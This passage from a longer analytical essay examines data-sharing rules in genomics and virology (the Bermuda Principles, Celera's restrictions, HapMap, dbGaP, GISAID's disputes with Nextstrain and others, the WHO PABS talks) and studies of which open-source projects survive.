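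Some scientists objected that the data would be unreliable. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, did not mind if some centres released data nightly but opposed requiring all centres to do so. Sulston replied that the nightly data was only a preliminary version, which people could ignore, and did not affect the quality of the finished sequence.

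The conflict over credit was harder to resolve. Scientists build careers on papers, and a team that released its data every night gave its competitors the material for the papers it hoped to write. Some laboratory heads had already worried in the early 1990s about how early release would affect their junior researchers. In the worm community, the central laboratories refrained from using the data before others did. That was a lot to ask of human geneticists, who were competing to find disease genes.

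### How the funders enforced daily release

Each centre declared on a shared website which regions of the genome it planned to sequence. From 1997, a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year, so a centre that released little could not reserve much. At the annual meetings, participants compared what each centre had promised with what it had delivered. Centres also agreed to exchange raw data so that two other centres could reassemble each set and look for mistakes.

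The penalties were mostly informal. One participant, Elbert Branscomb, called the method "punishment by public humiliation". Laboratories that didn't comply also risked losing a grant and being excluded from the most prestigious project in biology. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that few laboratories released data every day, especially before 1998. In 1997 some were still releasing it only every three months, largely for technical reasons.

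Germany's research ministry let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies privileged access for three months. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote that Germany would not be part of the project if this continued. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories from the policy. It later said that it could trace no patents to the companies' privileged access.

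The rule disadvantaged other countries more than the United States. American law allowed inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries had no such grace period. Daily release could therefore prevent a German or French laboratory from patenting even a real discovery about what a gene does. The Japanese funding agency never formally adopted the Bermuda rules, but allowed its scientists to follow them. The French national centre released its own human sequence daily, but made no such promise for collaborations with other laboratories.

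### What Celera's restrictions cost

In 1998 Venter and Adams left to start a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster and sell access to it. The public project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 up to 2003. Its leaders cited daily release as a reason for Congress to keep funding them, since a company could change its mind about giving data away. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera had used the public project's data while restricting access to its own.

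The race created a natural experiment, because for up to two years some genes were available only from Celera while others were in the public domain. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research but could not pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. It was already known that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

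Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the two groups of genes. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known at the time of her study. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3 per cent were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4 per cent of the others. If Celera's genes had been studied and used in tests at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests.

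Those figures probably overstate the damage. The public project chose to sequence some medically important genes first, so the genes left to Celera had attracted less research even before 2001. When Williams adjusted for each gene's earlier publications, the estimated loss fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

She also ran two tests that did not depend on comparing Celera's genes with others. In the first, she followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they entered the public domain. In the second, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes were released later, so the two groups were probably similar. The number of new papers per year soon evened out, but the genes released later still had fewer known links to diseases and other traits. The results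 were consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

Williams's estimates measure only the effect of the restrictions, given that Celera was competing with the public project. They do not settle whether Celera did more harm than good. If that competition made the public project finish sooner, research on every gene may have started earlier.

### Why gene patents had no comparable effect

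Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research or products. Genes that were later patented were already attracting more research than other genes, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. They instead compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, using 1,545 American applications filed from late November 2000. These two groups had received similar attention beforehand and continued to afterwards. The estimates generally ruled out a rise or fall of more than 5 to 15 per cent.

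A second test used differences in leniency among patent examiners. Applications reach examiners more or less at random, so an application's success depends partly on luck. This test also showed no important effect, although its estimates were less precise.

Celera's contracts and gene patents look similar in economic terms, since both can force a company to buy a licence before it sells a product. Sampat and Williams suggest that the difference was access to the sequence. A patent applicant had to disclose the sequence, which then appeared in the open databases that researchers used, whether or not the patent was granted. Celera's ban on redistributing its data kept its sequences out of those databases.

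| | Sequence in open databases? | Could the holder demand a licence for products? |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes, until the public project sequenced them | No | Yes |
| Genes first sequenced by the public project | Yes | No |
| Genes in granted patents | Yes | Yes, if the patent covered the product |
| Genes in rejected applications | Yes | No |

Williams's first test compares the top two rows, which differ in both columns, while the patent study compares the bottom two, which differ only in the second column. Both results can therefore be true if the main obstacle was getting and sharing the data rather than paying for a licence.

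That explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study varied disclosure alone. Some lawyers think that gene patents were too narrow to block much research, and few cases reached court to settle the matter. The patent study also leaves out older applications, which could remain secret if they failed. Its results do not show that banning patents makes data more open. Celera turned to restrictive contracts after largely failing to get patents on its sequences. Sampat and Williams warn that other companies may choose secrecy because the US Supreme Court ruled against patents on human genes in 2013.

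### The HapMap licence

The International HapMap Project, launched in October 2002, mapped common genetic differences among people with African, Asian and European ancestry. Its managers feared that someone would download the data, add a little and patent the result, which could block everyone else, so they required users to register and click to accept a licence. KEI (2025), a briefing on patent clauses in data-sharing agreements, reproduces the main terms. Users could not patent the genetic variants themselves, and could patent a particular use of a variant only if the patent left others free to use the data for other purposes. They could share the data only with people who had accepted the same licence.

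Without the last condition, someone who got the data from a friend would have been free to patent it. But the condition also stopped researchers from printing individual genotypes in journal articles, because readers had not accepted the licence. Although the aim was to keep the data open, the licence restricted redistribution much as Celera's contracts did. Williams's estimates are based on a company that charged for access, so they do not show how much harm HapMap's free licence did. They do suggest that such a restriction should end as soon as possible. HapMap's managers later dropped the registration requirement, and KEI reports that many participants thought it had served its purpose.

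Other projects still use contracts to prevent patents. Under an agreement last updated in October 2024, users of data from a public-private partnership on Parkinson's disease promise not to patent discoveries made with the data, except in rare cases that the partnership approves. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, also requires users to accept an access agreement, which has led to disputes.

### Credit for the people who produce the data

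A licence against patents did not help researchers who feared that others would publish their results first. In 2000 the NIH's genome institute responded by letting the producers of a sequence keep the right to publish the first assembly and the broad analysis of the whole genome. Anyone else could publish narrower studies, such as the identification of a particular gene. The line between broad and narrow studies was not always clear, and at a conference in 2001 scientists debated whether people could claim authorship of work they had not yet done.

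In 2003 the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, partly because Celera had used the public project's data. The resulting agreement applied to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to produce data or materials for other scientists. It gave each group a responsibility:

- Funders would support rapid release and pay for the infrastructure it needs.
- Producers would release data early and without restrictions on access.
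- Users would acknowledge the producers and treat them fairly.

The agreement extended early release well beyond the genome project, although it no longer required daily release. It was weak because it relied on etiquette. Users who rushed to publish risked their reputations but in most cases faced no formal penalty. A meeting in Toronto in 2009 extended early release to more kinds of data, including data on proteins. It also encouraged producers to publish a short statement of the data they were collecting and the analyses they planned, so that others would know which analyses to leave to them.

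A publication embargo is a firmer version of the same bargain. Users can download and analyse the data immediately, but they may not publish until a set date. Under an NIH policy that took effect in 2008, the people who had collected data for large studies of genes and disease had the exclusive right to publish for up to 12 months. This gave them credit without hiding the data, but other users had to wait to publish finished results, even ones that might be medically useful. Under the policy that replaced it in 2015, the NIH could hold human data back for up to six months, but users could publish as soon as it was released.

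Legal scholar Jorge Contreras sees these rules as compromises between groups with different interests. In *Bermuda's Legacy* (2010), he identifies five aims behind them: coordinating projects, advancing science, limiting patents, protecting the people whose DNA is studied and preserving data producers' right to publish first. Without a compromise, he told WashU, such collections of data "aren't going to be created".

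In *Constructing the Genome Commons*, his chapter in the 2014 book on knowledge commons, Contreras argues that genome data resembles one of Ostrom's common-pool resources more than a public good. Although the data itself is non-rival, the chance to publish a discovery first is rival because only one team can have it. He warns that treating the data simply as a public good could discourage people from producing it.

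The Human Genome Project is weak evidence for that warning. Its laboratories went on sequencing under rules that gave them little protection, but they depended on two funders who wanted the data released. Producers with other sources of money could more easily refuse. This dependence also distinguishes the laboratories from the irrigation societies Ostrom studied, which largely governed themselves. Contreras points out in *Leviathan in the Commons* that Ostrom did recognise governments' role in managing shared resources.

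The book also contains a response to Contreras by Geertrui Van Overwalle, subtitled "Plea for an 'Open Commons'". According to Frischmann and colleagues, she draws attention to the global setting of genome research. That setting mattered in the dispute with Germany, because a rule written mainly by American and British scientists had different consequences under German patent law.

### Controlled access to data about individuals

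The project's reference sequence came from anonymous donors and contained no medical records. Later studies combined the DNA of thousands of people with information about their health, and publishing all of it could have exposed the participants. In 2006 the NIH created the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Anyone can read its descriptions of the studies, but to see data on individuals, a researcher must describe the planned work and get an employer's signature. An NIH committee checks that the work fits what the participants consented to. Users promise not to try to identify anyone, and the NIH can withdraw access if they break the terms.

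In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that even summary figures carry some risk, because someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use a study's averages to work out whether that person had taken part. The NIH removed such figures from open access, but made most of them public again in 2018 after deciding that the benefits outweighed the risk.

Controlled access allowed teams to share data they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It also brought back some of the delay that the Bermuda Principles had removed. Researchers have to apply, say in advance what they are looking for, and wait for approval. Someone who wants to combine several datasets may need several approvals.

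Security became a larger part of the rules in 2025. From 25 January, researchers seeking new or renewed access to the NIH's controlled human genomic data had to attest that their computer systems met a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The requirement reduces the risk of theft but burdens small universities more than large ones. On 4 April the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases. Four days later, a Justice Department rule began to restrict commercial dealings that would give those countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans.

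These restrictions depend on where researchers work, as well as on what they plan to do and what participants agreed to. China could join the Human Genome Project in 1999 only because its funders accepted daily release. Chinese scientists can still download the reference sequence they helped to produce, but their institutions have been unable to apply for the individual data in dbGaP since April 2025.

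## GISAID: a virus database and its disputes over access

GISAID is a database of virus genomes. It opened in 2008 for influenza and now has the world's largest collection of genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Access is free, but users must identify themselves and accept a contract that protects the laboratories supplying the data. GISAID's founders hoped this protection would persuade laboratories to share data they were holding back. The contract also lets GISAID cut users off, and since 2021 scientists have complained about how it does so.

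### Why laboratories held back influenza data

A virus genome is easy to copy but hard to obtain, because someone has to collect samples from patients, poultry or wild birds and then sequence them. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett (2017), in *Data, disease and diplomacy*, drew on more than 20 interviews to identify three obstacles to sharing the results. Scientists feared that others would use their data to publish first. Governments worried that being seen as the source of an outbreak would hurt trade, and that they might not get the vaccines companies developed from their viruses. Funders disliked paying for a database indefinitely.

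H5N1 bird flu made these problems urgent. It reappeared in people in 2003 and killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. The main influenza database, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, kept its H5N1 data in a private section to reassure the affected countries. Only scientists who supplied such data could see it. In February 2006 Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist, received the first sample of the virus from Africa. The database offered her access to the private section in exchange for her sequence. She refused and put the sequence in GenBank, an open archive run by the US government.

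GenBank solved the problem of secrecy but gave contributors little in return, because anyone can download its data anonymously. Scientists from poorer countries complained that others had presented findings from their samples without telling them or naming them as authors. Companies had also used samples from Southeast Asia to develop vaccines that many of the affected countries could not afford. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then had the most human cases, stopped sharing virus samples with the World Health Organization (WHO).

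That August, more than 70 scientists had proposed a compromise in the journal *Nature*. Members of a new consortium would share data with each other first, then move it to the open archives within six months. Embargoes in human genomics had given data producers a similar head start. The letter's first author was Peter Bogner, a studio executive who knew about licensing media content but had no background in influenza. He paid most of the start-up costs, a seven-figure sum, and spent the next year and a half working out the details with scientists, lawyers and governments. The final arrangement dropped the six-month limit, so data stays under GISAID's terms unless the contributor also releases it elsewhere.

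### The access agreement and the bodies behind it

Any individual can get an account by proving their identity and accepting the access agreement, which came into force in May 2008. Users promise to:

- credit the laboratories that supplied the data;
- make "best efforts" to collaborate with the laboratory where the data originated;
- give the data only to other registered users, and not copy it to other databases;
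- place no restrictions of their own on the data.

Companies can use the data to develop products. Contributors keep any rights they had in the data, which GISAID argues they would lose in an open archive.

Elbe and Buckland-Merrett describe three GISAID governing bodies meant to work independently. A board of trustees protected GISAID from political and commercial interests, a Scientific Advisory Council oversaw the science, and a Database Technical Group helped design the database. Germany became the official host in 2009, after a legal dispute involving the original Swiss operators. A German non-profit association administers GISAID, and donations, grants and in-kind help from public institutions support it. GISAID conceded in April 2023 that its governance had not kept up with its growth to more than 50 staff in 18 countries.

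The agreement seems to have encouraged sharing. In 2013 Chinese scientists immediately released the H7N9 influenza genomes from the first human cases, and within weeks other researchers had used them to make and test candidate vaccine viruses. In *GISAID*, Shu and McCauley (2017) contrast this with the slow release of Ebola and MERS data through open archives. Both worked at WHO influenza centres, and McCauley co-chaired GISAID's scientific council. They also acknowledge that influenza is unusual because laboratories monitor it all year round to choose vaccines. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference was due to the agreement.

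The pandemic greatly enlarged the database. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* (Ladner and Sahl, 2023) reports that more than 5,700 laboratories in 222 countries and territories had contributed 15.5 million coronavirus genomes by May 2023. Fewer than a million influenza genomes were available at the time. The coronavirus total had reached 17.6 million by the end of January 2026. In November 2026, GISAID (2026) reported 22.7 million submissions across all its databases, which also cover mpox and several other viruses.

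### Complaints from users, 2021 to 2023

In December 2020 Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked GISAID for a data feed. It would have supplied new genomes automatically, so that she could display mutations in the university's genome browser. Instead, she lost access to two bulk files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time. Wadman (2021) reported her case in the *Science* article *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*. A dozen scientists complained to Wadman of opaque decisions, unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. Many would not be named because they feared losing access.

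The clause on "best efforts" caused a dispute in March 2023. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had briefly shared genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan in January 2020. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, found the data. She and colleagues outside China saw evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market, and they told the WHO.

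On 13 March GISAID warned Débarre that publishing before the Chinese team, whose own paper was under review, would be "scooping" and would break the agreement. She was free to discuss her analysis with peers. On 21 March, after the group had released a report, GISAID suspended the accounts of the report's authors. In emails included in GISAID (2023), it said this was because the China CDC had complained and none of the authors had answered the warning. Science Chronicle (2025) reports that GISAID soon lifted the restrictions on all of them.

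Both sides had been in touch with the China CDC, but they disagreed about the nature of that contact. GISAID said the Chinese scientists had told it that the group merely announced its intention to publish. GISAID invited evidence to the contrary, but it had heard only the complainant's version when it concluded that the group had not made its best efforts. The clause could also let a contributor who declines to collaborate delay other people's work for a long time. In this case, the data concerned the origin of a pandemic and was already three years old.

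A month later *Science* published a longer investigation, based on more than 70 sources. One case involved researchers at Scripps Research in California, whose paper contradicted GISAID's claim to have been the first to share coronavirus genomes. On the day the paper appeared, a GISAID representative calling himself Steven Meyers wrote to a researcher who worked with them, "Good luck with getting further support". The Scripps team then lost its data feed for about a week. GISAID blamed a technical fault. The investigation also reported suspicions that "Meyers" was Bogner, which Bogner denied.

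In *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*, the South China Morning Post reported GISAID's statement that it had never retaliated against anyone. GISAID said most suspensions followed breaches such as reposting data on other websites, and it promised to make a fair appeals process a "top priority". Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, called GISAID's conduct "secretive and punitive", but Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, said its rules on credit had helped scientists in developing countries. For example, the South African researchers who first reported the Omicron variant shared their sequences immediately and were still able to publish important papers on them.

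### The end of four data feeds

During the pandemic, GISAID supplied custom data feeds to some researchers and websites. These feeds were a privilege beyond an ordinary account, usually granted under a separate agreement. In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints*, a statement published on 20 January 2026, GISAID explained why it had ended four of the feeds. It did not name the users, but Nextstrain's developers identified the projects. The table draws on the statement and the letters GISAID published with it.

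| Feed | GISAID's reason | GISAID's evidence | When the feed ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| COG-UK, a British sequencing consortium | A researcher's password was shared, and data reached people without accounts | Identifying marks in the feed, and access logs | About January 2025, without notice; formal letter on 3 January 2026 |
| outbreak.info, a site that tracked variants | The site went weeks without updates | A complaint, then download logs | By 12 February 2025 |
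| Nextstrain, which draws family trees of viruses | Few people downloaded its regional data packages | Download counts | 1 October 2025 |
| CoV-Spectrum, another variant tracker | Anonymous visitors could retrieve protected data | Test queries on the site | Site not updated from about mid-October 2025; formal letter on 14 December |

The letter in GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence* (2026) shows how the marks worked. GISAID had added distinctive details to the COG-UK researcher's copy of the data, so when those details turned up elsewhere, it knew which feed the data had come from. GISAID also wrote that staff at another laboratory had called the researcher's password "our credentials".

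GISAID and the developer seem to agree that there were gaps in outbreak.info's updates. The developer attributed them to changes in staff and data processing, according to GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence* (2026). GISAID replied that he had promised daily updates and never reported a problem. Its letter listed 37 days when he downloaded data without updating the site, and an earlier 46-day period with no downloads.

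The dispute over CoV-Spectrum is about what counts as sharing sequences. Its developer said that nobody had ever been able to download sequences in bulk. GISAID responded that visitors could retrieve lists of mutations, along with details such as the date and place of each sample. A coronavirus genome differs from a standard reference genome at relatively few positions, so anyone with the reference and a complete list of differences can rebuild it. GISAID's *Individual Three redacted correspondence* (2026) includes queries that GISAID says reconstructed records from Australia and Austria in this way. The developer had agreed to prevent the reconstruction of data as well as direct downloads. If the queries worked as GISAID describes, the developer broke that agreement, even if the site never offered complete sequences for download.

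### What GISAID and Nextstrain disagree about

Nextstrain's case is the best documented because both sides published emails. They agree that GISAID began supplying the feed in January 2020, ended it on 1 October 2025 and offered to produce the trees itself. They also agree that 79 people downloaded Nextstrain's regional packages a total of 88 times between March and September 2025. GISAID said its resources were limited and that such low use did not justify the work.

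Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, reply for Nextstrain that GISAID counted the wrong thing, because the feed's main purpose was to update Nextstrain's public website, which had more than 71,000 page views in the same seven months. The packages began only in May 2020, to let others check the analyses, since Nextstrain could not pass on the data itself. The dates support this account. In one email in *Individual Four redacted correspondence* (2026), GISAID first states that the feed was authorised only for updating the packages, then acknowledges that it had also permitted the feed's use for Nextstrain's global tree.

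GISAID has a better case on whether Nextstrain went beyond its permission. It said it had approved one global tree, while Nextstrain was producing 56 trees and a separate forecasting dashboard. Trevor Bedford and Richard Neher answer that GISAID had known about the regional trees since May 2020 because it hosted the files for them, but this does not address the dashboard. Bedford also admits that in March 2020 he publicly posted sample dates and locations, mistakenly believing that the rules allowed it, and says he removed them when GISAID objected.

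The two sides also give different accounts of GISAID's offer to produce the trees. GISAID says that Bedford accepted it and never followed up. He did accept it in an email of 27 October. But ten days later, he and Neher wrote publicly that having GISAID run the analysis was neither viable nor desirable, because their methods changed constantly and they wanted to keep their own work separate. They remained open to displaying trees that GISAID had made and labelled as its own. They and GISAID did not correspond after that.

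In February 2026 members of all four projects issued a joint reply to GISAID's statement. In a post announcing it, *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, Bedford and Neher (2026) accused GISAID of rewriting history and said they no longer expected the feed to return. A rumour had also spread online that GISAID was demanding about $100,000 a year for continued access. GISAID denied this, and Nextstrain removed the claim from its account.

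### Who decides, and what users lose

GISAID's staff investigate complaints and audit how people use the data. A Compliance Board, which was not one of the three founding bodies, decides at least some cases. When outbreak.info's developer appealed in April 2025, the board replied that it had made the original decision and that it had reviewed the appeal and upheld the result. In Valencia's water court, by contrast, the head of the canal in dispute takes no part in the ruling. None of the letters GISAID published offers an appeal to anyone outside the organisation, although GISAID had promised a fair process two years earlier.

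The penalties differ greatly. The researchers who wrote the Wuhan report temporarily lost their accounts and all access to the data. The users who lost feeds kept their accounts, so GISAID is right that they can still do research like anyone else. But for a website that follows a virus from week to week, losing a feed can put an end to it. Under the download limit Hinrichs described in 2021, collecting 17.6 million sequences would take 1,760 downloads. GISAID also told COG-UK, outbreak.info and CoV-Spectrum to delete the data they already had.

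The breaches also differ. Users lost the feed both for sharing a password and for having an out-of-date website, though only the shared password can expose contributors' data to people who never accepted the agreement. Nextstrain lost its feed over low downloads, and GISAID raised unapproved uses only afterwards. GISAID nevertheless presents all four cases on its home page as examples of non-compliance.

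GISAID also decides at its own discretion who receives a feed. It gave feeds to several government agencies, sometimes without being asked. When Nextstrain requested the same file that other sites received, GISAID called the idea that anyone is entitled to a feed "unrealistic". Nextstrain also asked how a website could apply for a feed and got no answer.

It is hard to judge how common unfair treatment is. The known cases are few compared with the tens of thousands of users, and at least some involved real breaches. But scientists who fear losing access have a reason to keep quiet, and GISAID chose which letters to publish.

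### Leaving for the open archives

Nextstrain still publishes weekly analyses using data from the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which consists of GenBank, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. The three databases exchange data and let anyone download and republish it. Some scientists had long preferred them. In January 2021 Rolf Apweiler, co-director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, and others urged researchers to post coronavirus genomes in open archives. According to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*, his reason was that GISAID's ban on resharing was slowing research on new variants.

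Nextstrain could take its software elsewhere but not GISAID's data, because the access agreement forbids copying the data to other databases. Only the contributors can submit their genomes elsewhere, and many countries submit mainly to GISAID. The open archives therefore have many recent genomes from some places and very few from others. A variant that emerges in a poorly covered country may not appear in them until it reaches a country that submits to them.

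GISAID's *222 Countries SARS CoV 2 data sharing* (2026) reports that, on average, 90 per cent of a country's sequences are available only through GISAID. If each country counts equally in this average, the Bahamas, with 422 sequences, affects it as much as a country with millions. The figure does not mean that 90 per cent of all sequences are missing from the open archives, but it does suggest that for many smaller countries there is little data anywhere else.

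A 2025 Think Global Health article that is highly critical of GISAID also faults the open INSDC archives for anonymous downloads and a near-total lack of governance. Governments run or fund these archives and could cut their budgets or block access in a political dispute. A newer database, Pathoplexus, is run by scientists and uses open-source software, but it is still small.

As a compromise, Peiris suggested that GISAID hold new data for a limited time and then pass it to GenBank, which would give contributors time to publish and eventually give everyone unrestricted access. This is close to the plan in the 2006 letter. GISAID replied that it had no mechanism or plan for such transfers, and that contributors could release their data themselves. A time limit would probably reduce the harm from disputes like Nextstrain's, but GISAID would still control the most recent data, which is needed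 to track new variants.

### The WHO talks on pathogen data and benefits

Indonesia's dispute with the WHO led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, which set terms for sharing potentially pandemic influenza viruses and the benefits from them. The framework does not cover other pathogens, and according to Third World Network, it never fully resolved how to handle genetic sequences. In May 2025 WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year.

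*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals presented in July 2026. Under the African group's model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data and provide access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both would use databases recognised by the WHO and attach permanent identifiers to samples and sequences. The proposals differ on whether users must register and whether they can download raw data, the same issues that separate GISAID from GenBank.

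The two sides also disagree about when users' obligations should begin. More than 80 countries, mostly in the African group and an alliance of developing countries, want contracts that tie access to benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that binding every user, even in early research, could slow science and drive people to other sources. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that by September negotiators broadly agreed on the steps after a country detects a pathogen: assess the risk, notify the WHO, share samples and sequences through designated bodies, and label them with identifiers. They had not agreed on whether these steps would be compulsory.

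Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, opposes any use of data access as leverage. A company may be able to get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, and proving which copy it used can be difficult. He proposes that governments instead enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise and buy pandemic products. GISAID's experience partly supports him. It used its marks to trace a leak to one feed, but GISAID says CoV-Spectrum exposed data on 17 million genomes before it ended their agreement. Love's proposal would secure vaccines without restricting data, but it would not help scientists who want credit.

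The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw significant progress on access and benefits. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March, and member states aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

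## Open-source software and wikis: which projects last

The evidence on GISAID comes from a few disputes at one institution. Open-source projects and wikis number in the hundreds of thousands and leave public records of nearly everything their members do, so researchers can compare those that lasted with those that didn't.

Open-source software is code under a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and pass it on. A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Both cost almost nothing to copy, but they depend on people giving their time. Anyone can suggest a change to most software projects, but only a maintainer, someone who keeps the project working, can accept it. On a wiki, edits usually appear at once and other members undo the bad ones. Penalties start with a rejected change or an undone edit, and persistent offenders lose their accounts. Members who cannot agree may fork the project,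 which means they leave with a copy and continue it under other rules.

### What became of 174,333 projects

Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, summarise five years of research on SourceForge, then the leading host for open-source projects. They used records on 107,747 projects from 2006 and 174,333 from 2009, along with survey responses from 1,403 developers.

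They judged projects differently before and after the first public release. Before it, a project succeeded if it produced a release and was abandoned if it stopped without one. After it, a project succeeded if it made at least three meaningful releases that were useful to at least a few people. It counted as abandoned if it stopped before its third release, or if it made three or more in under six months and then stopped. A tool that two biologists write for a few colleagues could therefore count as a success, as Linux does.

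| State in 2009 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 67,126 | 39% |
| Active, no release yet | 16,806 | 10% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 53,450 | 31% |
| Active after a first release, outcome unclear | 12,052 | 7% |
| Successful after a first release | 24,899 | 14% |

More than two thirds of the projects had been abandoned. Even among those that had published something and had a clear outcome, only about a third succeeded. Some of the projects were student exercises that nobody meant to continue, so the figures overstate the failure rate of serious projects.

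Before the first release, the leader mattered most. Projects did better if the leader worked hard, set clear goals and kept up the documentation. A statistical model using such traits classified 71 per cent of 683 projects correctly, only moderately better than chance. The model for released projects classified 448 of 500 correctly, or 90 per cent. Its best predictors were downloads, bug reports, feature requests, leadership, and help from people outside the team.

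The 90 per cent figure partly reflects how success is defined. A released project needs users to count as successful, so downloads are partly built into the outcome. Schweik and English argue that users also cause success, because they report faults, suggest features and sometimes join the team. That is plausible, and it is the opposite of Hardin's pasture, where more users deplete the resource. But a project that has survived for years has also had more time to accumulate downloads.

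After the first release, projects were more likely to succeed if they had small, well-defined tasks and financial backing. Trust among developers, their particular motives and cultural differences within the team did not distinguish successful projects from failed ones. Of 190 successful projects with several developers, 99 had collaborators on different continents, and many developers had rarely or never met their colleagues. This is some evidence that cooperation can survive without the face-to-face communication that participants had in Ostrom's experiments.

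Few projects had much formal governance. Most had one to three developers, and in most of them, successful or not, one leader made the major decisions. Programmers call such a leader a "benevolent dictator". Many developers did not realise that they had rules, because the version-control software, which stores the code and determines who can change it, enforced them. Successful projects with larger teams had somewhat more formal systems.

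Ostrom's third principle, that people can take part in changing the rules they live under, did little to distinguish the small projects that lasted from those that did not. Two people working together have little need for formal rules about how to make decisions. A contributor who dislikes the leader's decisions can also leave with a copy of the code, an option that Valencian farmers sharing an irrigation canal did not have.

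### Forecasting survival at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, puts new projects through an Incubator. Each project manages its own work, but it has mentors, reports regularly and conducts its business on public mailing lists. It eventually either "graduates" and joins the foundation or "retires". To graduate, a project needs at least two releases, compliance with Apache's licence, and people from at least three organisations who have the right to change its code.

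Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects*, mapped month by month who answered whose emails and who worked on which files in 222 of these projects. They trained a neural network on four fifths of the projects, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Eight months into incubation, the network predicted with 93 per cent accuracy whether a project would graduate. Since 79 per cent of the projects graduated, it made about a third as many errors as always predicting graduation would have, although each test involved only about 44 projects.

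Projects did better with a small, focused group of programmers and a wider group taking part in discussions. One that failed, AriaTosca, shows why depending on a few people is still risky. Its forecast chance of success had reached 96 per cent when the senior developers became too busy with their day jobs. Newcomers wanted to contribute, but only a senior developer could accept their changes, and none had time. The project retired as a result, although it still had code and users.

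Graduation is not quite the same as survival, because a retired project may continue elsewhere. The foundation also looks for an active, varied community when it decides which projects graduate, so a model that measures activity is partly predicting the foundation's judgment of a project rather than the project's survival.

The patterns also don't carry over well from one foundation to another. In *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on several foundations. They report F1 scores, which combine how many forecasts of an outcome were correct with how many cases of it the model found. Their best model scored 95.6 out of 100 within Apache, but at most about 71 when they applied an Apache model to 161 projects at the Eclipse Foundation. Because 142 of those projects graduated, forecasting graduation for every one would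 have scored about 83. Some signals held in both foundations. For example, it helped if the same people stayed active in discussions from month to month.

Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, trained a language model to find sentences that state a rule or norm, such as a call for a 72-hour vote. It found 313,140 in about 1.2 million emails from 253 Apache projects. The model was 96.5 per cent accurate, but labelling every sentence as not a rule would have been about 95 per cent accurate. It missed about a third of the real rule statements, and about a third of the sentences it picked out were not rules. Graduated projects had more of these statements than retired ones, which may mean that they worked harder at governing themselves, but they also sent more email in general.

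Having many written rules on a subject does not seem to help projects last. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compared Apache's policies with the activities that members of 208 projects described in their emails. Where Apache had written more rules, members described their work in terms closer to the policy (a correlation of 0.74), but did not spend significantly more effort on those subjects. Following the policies closely on the most heavily regulated subjects, including licensing, committees and releases, did not predict graduation.

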